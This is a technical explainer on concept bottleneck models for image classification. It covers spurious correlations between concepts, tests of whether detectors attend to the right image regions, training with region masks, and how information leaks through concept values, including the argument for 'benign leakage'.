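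These detectors give different answers only on the 50 photographs whose cow and mountain labels differ, and the mountain detector gets all 50 wrong. If the builder labels a random tenth of the photographs, she can expect to include about five of the 50, with roughly a one in ten chance of including two or fewer. Five mistakes add little to the training loss, and a large network can memorise the exceptions. On photographs where cows and mountains are unrelated and each appears half the time, the mountain detector's accuracy falls to 50%.

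This is a *spurious concept correlation*, an association in the training data between a concept and another concept or feature that isn't part of its definition. The association may not hold in other data. When two yes-or-no features each appear in half of the images, their correlation is 1 − 2d, where d is the share of images in which only one of them appears. Here d is 0.05, so the correlation is 0.9.

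If d is 0, the two detectors agree on every labelled image, so they have the same loss however many images the builder labels. Training will still produce some detector, but which one depends on what is easier for the network to learn.

### What a detector can mistake for the concept

When the other feature is also on the concept list, the builder can calculate the correlation from the label table. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) did this for the usual bird data in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* and found 119 pairs of attributes with correlations above 0.6, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. In a set of German traffic signs, an octagonal shape and the word "stop" occur only together.

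A detector can also combine many weaker relations. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a bound on how well this can work. Suppose there are s clues of the form "if concept i has value r, concept j probably has value q". Each clue applies to at least a share β of the images, and is right at least 1 − α of the time when it applies. Then some detector can predict concept j from the other concepts alone with an error of at most

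α + (1 − β)ˢ.

If the clues apply independently, the second term is the chance that none of them applies. With ten clues, β = 0.3 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.078. So a detector could be 92% accurate without using any direct evidence of its concept, even if no single pair of concepts looks suspicious.

Correlations with the background are harder to notice because the background is usually unlabelled. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) gives the example of wings that always appear against blue. A detector trained on these images may use the blue as evidence of wings, even if the "wings" labels are correct.

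A detector can also exploit a concept's correlation with the target. With the species-level bird labels, for example, it can recognise the species and infer the bird's attributes from that. The target predictor can go wrong even when every detector is right. In Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land, a model may detect water perfectly and then use it to classify the bird. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that deleting the weights of such background concepts raised accuracy on land birds over water by 40 percentage points. However, accuracy on water birds fell by 23 points over land and 53 points over water, because the remaining weights no longer balanced. Retraining on the bird concepts alone produced a model that coped with unusual backgrounds.

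Someone still has to pick out the background concepts. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people or a language model mark the misleading concepts before retraining. This takes one judgement per concept rather than one per image, but it can't reveal a faulty detector. If the unit named "webbed feet" actually responds to water, a reviewer who judges it by name has no reason to remove it.

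### How strong the correlation has to be

Heidemann and colleagues measured the effect in computer-generated scenes, where they could set the correlation. Each dataset had 10,000 images containing two to four objects, and the concepts were six shapes. They trained concept detectors on scenes in which two of the shapes tended to appear together, then tested them on scenes in which the shapes were uncorrelated.

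As the correlation between the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) increased from 0 to 1, accuracy on the torus did not fall, while accuracy on the icosphere held up until the correlation reached about 0.9 and then dropped. With less training data, the drop began at lower correlations, probably because fewer scenes contained only one of the two shapes. At a correlation of 0.9, there would be about 500 such scenes in 10,000, but only 100 in 2,000.

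The next table shows accuracy on the unrelated scenes after training with pairs that always appeared together.

| Pair | First shape | Second shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% |
| Cone and icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |

In the first two rows, the network learned the torus and used it for both concepts. The scores below 50% may be because a scene with few objects is less likely to contain one shape if it contains the other. In the last row, the network learned neither shape properly. Accuracy also fell on shapes outside the pair. When cubes always came with tori, accuracy on cylinders, which were unrelated to either, fell to 77.2%. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy on cylinders back to about 98% but didn't help with cubes. The shared network had probably failed to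 learn features that cubes and cylinders have in common.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes identified concepts consistently up to a correlation of 0.5 and did worse beyond that, so 0.9 isn't a general safety limit. The limit presumably depends on how many counterexamples the data contain and how much harder the intended concept is to detect than the other feature.

### Evidence from photographs and x-rays

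Researchers don't have a version of their photographs with every correlation removed, so they have mostly checked which part of the image a detector uses. One tool is a *saliency map*, which scores each pixel by how much it contributes to an output. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made such maps for bird CBMs in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, using photographs on which the models had predicted the concept correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird for both jointly and independently trained models. For "leg colour", none of three mapping methods highlighted the leg.

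The researchers show only a few photographs, and suspect that existing saliency methods may be unsuitable for concept bottlenecks. Part of the problem could also be the bird labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* They used pictures of three playing cards, where the concepts were the cards and the target was the poker hand. When the cards appeared in many combinations, typically 70% to 80% of the positive saliency fell on the right card. For an ordinary network it was 30% to 40%, about the same as an even spread over the three cards. They then restricted the data to six fixed hands, one per class. Most detectors no longer picked out their own card, yet concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than before.

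The labels in the restricted data were correct for every picture. The problem was that some cards, such as the two and four of hearts, always appeared together. The four of clubs, by contrast, appeared in two different hands, and its detector learned to use the right card. On real chest x-rays, the saliency maps were less clear. Even for the best concept, just under 40% of the positive saliency fell inside the regions that radiologists outlined.

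Raman and colleagues blacked out either the part of an image that a concept describes or an unrelated part, then measured how much the predicted probability changed. If a detector uses the right part, the probability should change much more when that part is blacked out than when an unrelated part is. They tested models on images of birds and of everyday scenes, where the concepts were ten kinds of object.

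| Model | Birds: own part hidden | Birds: other part hidden | Scenes: own object hidden | Scenes: other object hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |

On the bird images, the model's predictions changed about as much whichever part was hidden. Hiding the tail often left the predicted tail colour unchanged, presumably because the model inferred it from the rest of the bird. Raman and colleagues recommend embedding models as a partial remedy, but the table gives little support for that, because their predictions change less when any part is hidden, including the part the concept describes.

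A detector can respond to the wrong part of a picture even when the concepts in its training data are uncorrelated. Raman and colleagues also generated pictures with a triangle or square at each of several positions, chosen independently, so that no shape gave any information about another. All their detectors reached perfect accuracy. They then searched for the pixel changes outside a concept's own position that would alter its prediction most. For the deepest networks, with seven layers, these changes moved the predicted probability by more than 0.9 on average. Such changes are designed to fool the network and may never occur in practice. When the researchers instead hid one shape in the two-shape pictures, the same kind of network responded largely as intended. Its prediction for a concept moved by 0.50 when that concept's own shape was hidden and by 0.05 when the other shape was.

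### TravelingBirds

An experiment by Koh and colleagues suggests that concept labels can help protect against misleading features, although from the evidence so far they seem to offer little protection. To make a dataset called TravelingBirds, they cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each of the 200 species its own type of background. In the training images, all the robins might appear against the sky. For the test images, they reassigned the backgrounds, so a robin might appear on a grassy plain.

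An ordinary network got 62.7% of the species wrong. The jointly and independently trained bottleneck models each got 48.2% wrong, and the sequentially trained one got 49.6% wrong. On the original photographs, the ordinary network was the most accurate of the four.

The bottleneck models did better because species share concepts. In training, a forest path identifies one species perfectly, which gives the ordinary network a shortcut. If 50 of the 200 species have black wings, birds with black wings appear in 50 kinds of place, and only one in 50 of them is on a forest path. The correlation between "forest path" and "black wings" is then about 0.12, whereas the correlation between "forest path" and its species is 1. Wing colour is a much simpler clue to this concept than a list of 50 places. Sharing would give no protection for an attribute found in only one species, but Koh and colleagues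 had already removed attributes found in fewer than ten.

The protection was also incomplete. A detector could still match every training label by memorising which places go with black wings, and the detectors seem to have done this to some extent. They got about 7% of the attributes wrong, compared with just over 3% on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues warn that the result depends on the concepts and on how the test data differ from the training data. If all the birds with black wings had appeared over water, sharing the concept across species would not have helped.

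### When a real correlation is useful

Some correlations between concepts reflect how the world works, and ignoring them would waste information. In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) point out that birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails. They use such relations to fill in uncertain concepts when a person has supplied the values of others.

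In the cow photographs, a mountain makes the odds of a cow 19 to 1. Suppose that the blurred outline of an animal favours "not a cow" by 4 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 19 to 4, or an 83% chance of a cow. This is correct if new photographs come from the same source, but if cows and mountains are unrelated in the new photographs, the chance is 20%.

Relying on a correlation makes sense when it will persist and the concept is hard to see, as when a branch hides a bird's tail. It's a poor idea when the user takes the concept value for an observation. A radiologist who reads "bone spur: present" will assume that the model found one in the image, not that it inferred one from a narrow joint. If a model stores the relations between concepts separately, as stochastic CBMs do, the user can see which relations it applies. But this only helps if the individual detectors have learned their own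 concepts.

### Tests a builder can run

The simplest test is to measure accuracy separately on images that contain only one of the two concepts, or to build a test set in which all four combinations of presence and absence are equally common. For "cow" and "mountain", this immediately shows that the mountain detector hasn't learned the intended concept. Heidemann and colleagues found that bird detectors did worse on images with only one of the two concepts when the correlation between them was close to 1. Finding such images can take a lot of work. At the rate in the cow example, finding 100 would require labelling about 2,000 random photographs for both concepts, which is 4,000 judgements. Searching deliberately for cows on beaches would take much less effort. Some combinations may not exist. For the traffic signs, Heidemann and colleagues had enough images to test only 18 of 903 pairs.

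Builders can also test a detector without counterexamples by removing the concept from an image and checking whether the prediction changes. When Heidemann and colleagues erased a bird's bill, the detectors for three bill attributes still predicted them with high confidence, and two did so even after the whole head was erased. On traffic signs showing the digits 1 and 2, erasing the 1 barely changed the prediction for either digit, but erasing the 2 changed both. The detector for "1" had seemed fine based on separate accuracy figures, so it's worth running more than one test.

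Any edit disturbs the image, so the prediction may drop for reasons unrelated to the concept. Yan and colleagues therefore compared two edits of the same image, one covering the concept's region and one covering an equal area elsewhere on the object. By chance, covering the concept's region would cause the larger drop in 50% of cases. For a concept embedding model, it did so in 51% of cases for parts of everyday objects and 83% for cartoon birds.

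To check whether a saliency map peaks in the right region, someone must outline that region on each test image. The result also depends on how strict the check is. Yan and colleagues count a hit if a square window around the peak, covering 16% of the image, touches the region.

Agreement between separately trained models is not enough to show that a detector has learned the intended concept. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five CBMs on the bird photographs and connected each detector to the other models' target predictors. Accuracy fell by only 0.49 percentage points on average, which suggests that the detectors assign similar values to the concepts. But all five models learned from the same photographs and could have picked up the same shortcut.

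### Remedies and what they cost

The gains in this table are not on a common scale, because the researchers measured different things.

| Remedy | Measured gain | Labelling cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More counterexamples | Icosphere accuracy of 93.4% instead of 71.9% | About 300 more counterexamples per 10,000 images |
| Giving counterexamples more weight | Icosphere accuracy up from 71.9% to 80.6% | None, if both concepts already have labels |
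| Outlining regions on 5% of the images | Saliency peaks near the right region 29 to 65 points more often | Outlines on 53 to 2,250 images |
| Example-level labels with varied combinations | 70% to 80% of saliency on the right playing card; far less for most cards with six fixed hands | One judgement per concept and image |

The first two rows come from Heidemann and colleagues, who trained the same kind of detector at correlations of 0.94 and 0.88, though not to test the effect of adding counterexamples. If each shape appears in half the scenes, counterexamples (scenes with only one of the two shapes) make up about 3% of the data at the higher correlation and 6% at the lower. Doubling their share thus raised accuracy by 21.5 points. For the cube, paired with the cone, a similar change raised accuracy from 75.6% to 91.9%. At the 3% rate, collecting 300 more counterexamples at random would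 mean labelling another 10,000 images, so a builder would do better to search for them or generate them.

Reweighting multiplies the loss on the existing counterexamples. In the cow data, a weight of 19 would make the 50 counterexamples count as much as the other 950 photographs. The best weights in the experiments were between 12 and 18. At a correlation of 0.88, reweighting raised icosphere accuracy from 93.4% to 97.0%. It can't help at a correlation of 1, because there are no counterexamples to reweight. Heidemann and colleagues trained a separate network for each concept and had only one correlated pair of concepts. With 112 bird attributes, an image may be a counterexample for one pair but reinforce the correlation in another.

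Raman and colleagues found that detectors gave steadier predictions after training on a larger share of the concept combinations in a dataset. However, they removed all the images with the excluded combinations, so the models trained on less variety also had less data. The playing cards are a clearer sign that variety matters. Labelling each image individually would not, by itself, have helped with the six fixed hands, because every picture of a given hand shows the same cards. For the birds, labelling each photograph instead of each species takes about 59 times as many judgements.

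### Training with region masks

An outline tells the network where the concept is, which a yes-or-no label doesn't. Yan and colleagues use such outlines, or *region masks*, in their evidence-aligned CBM. The image network divides a picture into a 16 × 16 grid and computes a vector F(p) for each square p. The score for concept c is an average over the grid:

z_c = average over p of (w_c · F(p) + b_c),

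where w_c and b_c are learned. Each square's contribution is therefore visible. Three extra losses then use the masks:

1. The features inside the region must match the weights of the right concept better than those of other concepts.
2. The contributions should be positive inside the region and negative outside it.
3. Blurring the region should lower the concept's score more than blurring another part of the object.

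The model uses masks only during training. The next table shows how often the saliency map peaked near the right region when the researchers provided masks for none, 5% or all of the training images. In all three cases, every training image had its concept labels.

| Dataset | No masks | 5% of images | All images | Images with masks at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building façades | 49.2% | 78.1% | 91.3% | 53 |
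| Animal and vehicle parts | 35.6% | 86.1% | 89.7% | 260 |
| Object parts | 39.9% | 69.2% | 83.6% | 619 |
| Faces | 64.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1,187 |
| Cartoon birds | 33.2% | 97.8% | 99.6% | 2,250 |
| Bird photographs | 17.8% | 81.7% | 98.4% | 200 |

With masks on 5% of the images, the model beat all twelve existing CBMs in the comparison on every dataset. The masks hardly changed concept precision, which on the cartoon birds was 99.0% without masks and 99.4% with all of them. It would therefore have been hard to tell from precision that, without masks, the maps peaked in the wrong place two thirds of the time.

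The number of boxes or outlines to draw depends on how many concepts each image shows. Judging by the test images, a façade has about two marked elements, so 53 façades need roughly 110 boxes. The animals and vehicles have seven or eight parts each, so 260 images need about 2,000 outlines. Concepts such as "young" or "small bird" have no region to outline, and Yan and colleagues trained those on labels alone.

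Training a map to peak in the right place and then checking where it peaks is a generous test. Features at one grid square can carry information from elsewhere in the image, so the map may look right while the detector still depends on other parts. Yan and colleagues checked this by covering regions with a plain colour, an edit they hadn't used in training. These are the results for the bird photographs:

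| Losses used with the masks | Map peaks near the right part | Covering the right part lowers the score more than covering another area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Matching and location (1 and 2) | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| Blurring (3) | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% |

The matching and location losses made the maps almost perfect without making the detectors rely noticeably more on the right part. The blurring loss did nearly the opposite. A builder who checked only the maps would have approved the model in the second row, although its response to covering a part was about the same as with no masks.

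## Testing whether concepts carry information they should not

A detector can respond to the right part of an image, label every photograph correctly, and still pass on information that doesn't belong to its concept. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a model that has to tell cats from dogs by "fur" and "tail", although both animals have both. With made-up numbers, the detector might put out these values:

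| Photograph | Fur | Tail | Rounded values | Fur minus tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1, 1 | 0.12 |
| Dog | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1, 1 | −0.12 |

All four concept predictions are correct, and the rounded values are the same for both animals. But a target predictor that computes 10 × (fur − tail) and answers "cat" if the result is positive classifies both photographs correctly. This is called *leakage*, where a concept's value carries information beyond whether the concept is present. A user who sees "fur: 0.81" cannot tell that 0.81 also means "dog". If she confirms that the dog has fur by setting the value to 1, fur − tail becomes 0.07 and the model's answer changes to "cat".

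A "cow" detector that responds to mountains uses the wrong feature, so it will be wrong about a cow on a beach. Leakage is a different fault, because the fur detector may never be wrong about fur. Covering the fur might lower its score on both animals, as it should, so tests for a wrong feature can miss leakage completely.

### Two formal kinds of leakage

The definitions use *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

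I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B).

Here H(A) is the entropy of A, or the uncertainty about it, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains once B is known. If A is a fair coin flip, H(A) is 1 bit. I(A; B) is then 1 bit if B reveals the result and 0 if B is unrelated to the flip.

Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for the number or vector that the model passes on for it, and Y for the target. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the two kinds that researchers usually distinguish:

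- *Task leakage*: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The model's value for a concept contains more information about the target than the true value does.
- *Inter-concept leakage*: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The model's value for one concept contains more information about another concept than the true value does.

If half of the photographs show cats and half show dogs, the true value of "fur" is always 1 and contains no information about the animal, but the detector's exact value contains 1 bit. If the concept list also includes "retractable claws", which cats have and dogs don't, the detector's value for "fur" also contains 1 bit about the claws and so shows both kinds of leakage.

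These inequalities can miss leakage in a poor detector. If the true concept contains 0.5 bits about the target, and the detector loses 0.2 of them but adds 0.1 of something else, the total falls and the inequality for task leakage doesn't hold. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids this by asking what the predicted values add for someone who already knows the true ones:

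I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

This quantity can't exceed I(Y; X | C), the information about Y that the whole image adds beyond the concepts, so it is zero whenever the concepts are complete. The usual species-level bird labels are complete by construction, so on that dataset the measure is zero even for a detector that recognises the species first and then looks up its attributes. Inter-concept leakage can still occur there.

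The measure can also count harmless information as leakage. Yes-or-no labels don't record whether a wing is jet black or dark grey, but a detector's score may. If the shade helps to identify the species, the measure counts it as leakage, even though shade is part of wing colour.

### What encourages it

Joint training rewards leakage directly. If the detector outputs 0.93 for both concepts on both animals, the target predictor can do no better than chance, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Lowering one value to 0.81 adds 0.14 to the concept loss but reduces the task loss to 0.26, so with λ = 1 the total loss falls. A larger λ penalises leakage more heavily but doesn't rule it out, because the predictor can use smaller differences. Values of 0.93 and 0.92, with a weight of 120 instead of 10, give the same task loss and add only 0.01 to the concept loss.

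Sequential training removes this reward because the detector is trained without the target. The predictor can still use any differences the decimals happen to contain. In independent training, the predictor is trained only on the true values, 0 and 1, so it never learns to use the decimals, even if they contain something useful.

Concept embedding models can leak more information than plain CBMs because they pass on a whole vector for each concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that this may make them less interpretable. A model also gains more from leakage when its concept list is incomplete, because the missing information has no other way to reach the final prediction. This would explain why the plain CBM in Kalampalikis and colleagues' eight-concept clothing task did far better than the true concepts allow.

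### Leakage without joint training

Margeloiu and colleagues had blamed joint training and suggested training the detector without the target. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this isn't enough. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a detector for the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Every concept label was therefore "absent". They then froze the detector and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the detector's two output probabilities. Since the true concept values never varied, the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%.

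A concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the detector's boundary between "present" and "absent", so it varies with the shape of the digit even when the answer is always "absent". The output for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

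Mahinpei and colleagues then used concepts with no meaning. Each concept counted as "present" if a randomly weighted sum of the pixels fell below a random cutoff. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time among images of 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
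| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The gap between the columns, which grows from 3 points to 14, comes from leakage. The middle column rises because the concept values themselves contain information about the target. The answers to a hundred arbitrary yes-or-no questions about an image reveal a good deal about which digit it shows. This isn't leakage by the formal definitions, but it means a concept can help predict the target without meaning anything to a person.

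The amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. On artificial data with three concepts, the true concept values predicted the target with 74.5% accuracy. The outputs of a detector that was only 87.0% accurate on the concepts predicted the target with 95.9% accuracy. Passing those outputs through a sigmoid lowered the target accuracy to 89.5%.

### A missing concept that comes back

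The clearest case involved incomplete concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and trained a model to predict whether at least two of them were positive. The model received seven distorted functions of the numbers, but concept labels for the signs of only two of the numbers.

The maximum accuracy possible from the true values of these two concepts is 75%. When the two signs agree, they determine the answer, and when they differ, the answer depends on the third number. The best possible AUC is 0.875, which a network trained on the true values reached. The jointly trained CBM reached 0.999. Its two concept values still predicted their own concepts well (AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98), but each also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no information.

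Several remedies failed. The researchers added an unnamed unit to capture the missing concept, but it did so only in some runs, and the two named units still predicted that concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. When the researchers supplied labels for all three concepts, each unit still predicted the other two with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67.

They also tried concept whitening on another digit task, but could still predict any of three concepts from any of the axes. One reason is that whitening only removes correlations, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if u is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, u and u² are uncorrelated, yet u determines u².

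### Measuring how much a model leaks

The experiments above detect leakage by comparing a model with a predictor that receives the true concepts. A model whose detector makes many mistakes can lose that comparison and still leak. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, therefore estimate I(Y; Ĉ | C), in three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the target from the true concept values.
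2. Train another that receives both the true values and the model's values.
3. On held-out examples, compute the average of −log p for each classifier, where p is the probability it gives the correct target, and subtract the second average from the first.

For the cats and dogs, a classifier given only the true concepts assigns each correct answer a probability of 0.5, which is a log loss of 1 bit. If the other classifier assigns it 0.95, its loss is 0.07 bits, and the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.93 bits.

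Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on generated data in which they controlled how much extra information the concept values contained. They tried 30 levels of this leakage with 500 to 10,000 examples, 50 or 200 concepts, and three types of classifier. In nearly all settings, the estimated leakage fell as the true leakage fell. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the steadiest results.

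Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for mutual information. This can happen because the second classifier has more inputs and can overfit them. The experiments mainly check whether the estimate moves in the right direction. That is enough to rank models by leakage, but an estimate of 0.3 bits may not mean that the true amount is 0.3 bits. The tests used only artificial concept values, apart from a preliminary check on jointly trained CBMs, which gave the expected results.

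A cruder test doesn't require estimating information. In late 2026, Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that a photograph of a whale might get the labels of a bicycle, and retrained each model. Shuffling preserves the labels' frequencies and combinations but removes their relation to the images. A model that predicts only from the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100. The hard CBM and Park's own latent-class model both had 1.0% accuracy, and a stochastic CBM had 5.0%. The label-free CBM, trained on shuffled CLIP scores, had 65.3%, about the same as with unshuffled scores.

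The label-free result fits the earlier finding that random concept vectors work almost as well as named ones. The test shows how much information a design can leak, and a model trained on correct labels may leak less. However, the label-free CBM also became much less accurate when Park set all its concepts to their correct values.

### Hard values

Rounding the concept values removes the decimals, which are the simplest route for leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes two artificial datasets whose concepts contain no information about a binary target. A CBM with soft values still predicted the target with high accuracy, but rounding the values reduced accuracy to about 50%.

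Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as a value of 0.55 for a half-hidden tail. To keep some of it, the same researchers ran the detector several times with randomly chosen units switched off, rounded the concept values in each run, and averaged the rounded values. This raised accuracy on tasks where uncertainty about the concepts matters, and left accuracy near 50% where the concepts were uninformative. Averaging the unrounded values gave higher accuracy on every dataset, which the researchers attributed to leakage returning.

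Hard concept values can still leak information through mistakes. If a jointly trained detector marks "fur" as absent on dogs, the target predictor can use the error to recognise dogs. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that concepts irrelevant to the target can also be used this way. Such leakage lowers concept accuracy, but the drop can be tiny. With 112 attributes, a detector could distinguish 112 cases by which single value it gets wrong in each photograph, while concept accuracy stayed above 99%. If the detector is trained without the target, training doesn't reward such errors.

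Hard models are also less accurate. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to missing concepts and to detectors that predict each concept separately. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and the detector gives each a probability of 0.5. If the model draws the two values independently, half of its draws will contain both or neither. A soft model can learn that two values of 0.5 mean "one or the other". For hard models, the researchers propose an autoregressive detector, which can learn that fur rules out scales.

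### Side channels and information penalties

To account for missing concepts, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, z, made of unnamed yes-or-no units that the model learns from the data. The target predictor still receives at least as much information, but some of it can pass through z, so the model has less need to encode it in the named concepts. They report that this improved the accuracy of hard CBMs without worsening the concept predictions or making corrections less effective.

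Their design lets a user switch the side channel off. A small extra network learns which values of z are typical for a given combination of concepts, and the model averages over those instead of reading z from the image. Comparing its predictions in the two modes gives an estimate of how complete the concepts are:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X).

In the task with three signs, the target has 1 bit of entropy, and the two labelled concepts determine it half of the time, so they provide 0.5 bits of information about it. The whole input provides 1 bit, so the completeness is 0.5. The cats and dogs example would score 0. A low score indicates that important concepts are missing and that the model depends heavily on its unnamed units.

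*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* is less favourable to side channels, on the grounds that they increase accuracy but reduce interpretability and control. Both views can be right, because a user who leaves the channel on gets a more accurate answer but a less complete explanation of it.

Another approach penalises the information directly. An *information bottleneck* trains a representation to keep information about one quantity while compressing everything else. For a concept, this keeps I(Ĉᵢ; Cᵢ) high and pushes I(Ĉᵢ; X) down, so 0.93 for cats and 0.81 for dogs would move towards a common value. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes hard values as an improvised version of this idea.

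Mahinpei and colleagues recommend penalising the mutual information between concepts, but only if the concepts are independent. Bird attributes are not independent, and a penalty that forced a model to treat black wings and black crowns as unrelated would damage correct predictions. The paper also points out that leakage can be useful, because when soft values predict the target much better than hard ones, the concept list is probably irrelevant or too coarse, and an expert may be able to improve it.

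### The case for allowing some leakage

The main complaint about leakage is that it makes explanations unreliable. Havasi and colleagues argue that a person can never be sure whether a concept's value reflects the concept or encodes something else. In the experiment with three signs, the leaking models also made one concept look more important for the target than it was. Leakage also makes corrections work less well, because overwriting a value deletes whatever else it contained.

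Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embedding models, accepts that leakage can do harm but argues that some of it is necessary. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a target predictor that receives only the true concepts can't use the information about the label that remains in the image, I(Y; X | C). A model therefore has to leak to match an unconstrained network on such a task. So the aim should be to control leakage and allow only *benign leakage*.

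The definition splits what the model passes on for each concept into two parts. C̄ᵢ is the part that a correction changes, and Rᵢ is a remainder that it leaves alone. With R for all the remainders together, and the subscript −i for "all concepts except i", leakage is benign if

- *sufficiency* holds: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), and
- *localisation* holds: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ).

Sufficiency means that the remainders contain everything about the target that the concepts leave out. Localisation means that the correctable part of each concept still contributes as much as the true concept would. If the remainders encoded the bird's species, they would be sufficient. But "black wing" would then add nothing to the prediction, so localisation would fail wherever the true wing colour helps to identify the species.

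To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, the error on the target when every concept has been set to its label:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y).

Here g(x | C := c) is what the detector passes on after all the concepts have been corrected. The target predictor f then receives the true concepts C and the remainders R. If f is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is

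H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so lowering the loss raises I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires. A plain CBM has no remainder, and L_int is the loss that independent training uses for the target predictor.

This derivation does not imply localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. When the true concept values always arrive in the same units, it is easier for the network to read them there than to encode them again elsewhere.

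### The birds with 22 concepts

The main experiment uses the bird photographs with a random quarter of the attribute groups, which leaves 22 of the 112 concepts. The "hybrid" model has a large side channel of 500 unnamed units, which it passes to a linear target predictor along with the 22 concept probabilities. The comparison model is an independently trained CBM, which should leak very little.

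| Measure | Independent CBM | Hybrid with L_int |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average AUC of the concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Overlap with the independent CBM's five largest weights per species | 4.45 of 5 | 4.31 of 5 |

The overlap in the independent column is between two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points. Without L_int, the hybrid's overlap was only 2.01. Corrections also helped the hybrid with L_int more than they helped the independent CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaking model is no less interpretable by the usual measures, and that claims otherwise are unfalsifiable until someone defines "interpretable".

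The trends were similar on four other tasks, including one on animals that used 9 of their 85 concepts. There, L_int also made jointly trained plain CBMs more accurate than independent ones before any corrections. But the joint models have no separate remainder, so each correction deleted some of the leaked information and lowered their accuracy.

### What the interpretability measures can show

The accuracy result is strong evidence that a side channel can make up for missing concepts. The evidence on interpretability is weaker, because the AUC of the 22 concept units would be about the same whether the hybrid relied on the side channel a little or a lot. The extra information can pass through the 500 unnamed units, so the concept units need not carry any of it. In the cats and dogs example, concept accuracy stayed at 100% even when information leaked through the concept values themselves.

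The overlap is more informative because it shows that the largest weights belong mostly to the same named concepts in both models. But those concepts can still contribute less to a species' score than many unnamed units with small weights. Five concepts with a weight of 2 each can add at most 10, because their values are probabilities and can't exceed 1. Five hundred unnamed units with a weight of 0.1 each and a typical value of 1 can add 50. A reader shown the five largest weights would then see only a small part of what determined the answer.

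The accuracies suggest that the unnamed units matter a great deal. On at least a quarter of the photographs, the hybrid was right where the independent CBM was wrong. Some of those errors may come from the independent model's detector, since its target predictor wasn't trained on mistaken concept values. But after several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected.

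Espinosa Zarlenga answers that partial explanations are still useful, and that with incomplete concepts even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. The second point seems to confuse the prediction with the target. A hard CBM with too few concepts can't explain why a bird is a song sparrow, but anyone can recompute the model's prediction from the listed concept values, even when that prediction is wrong. Recomputing the hybrid's prediction also requires the 500 unnamed numbers.

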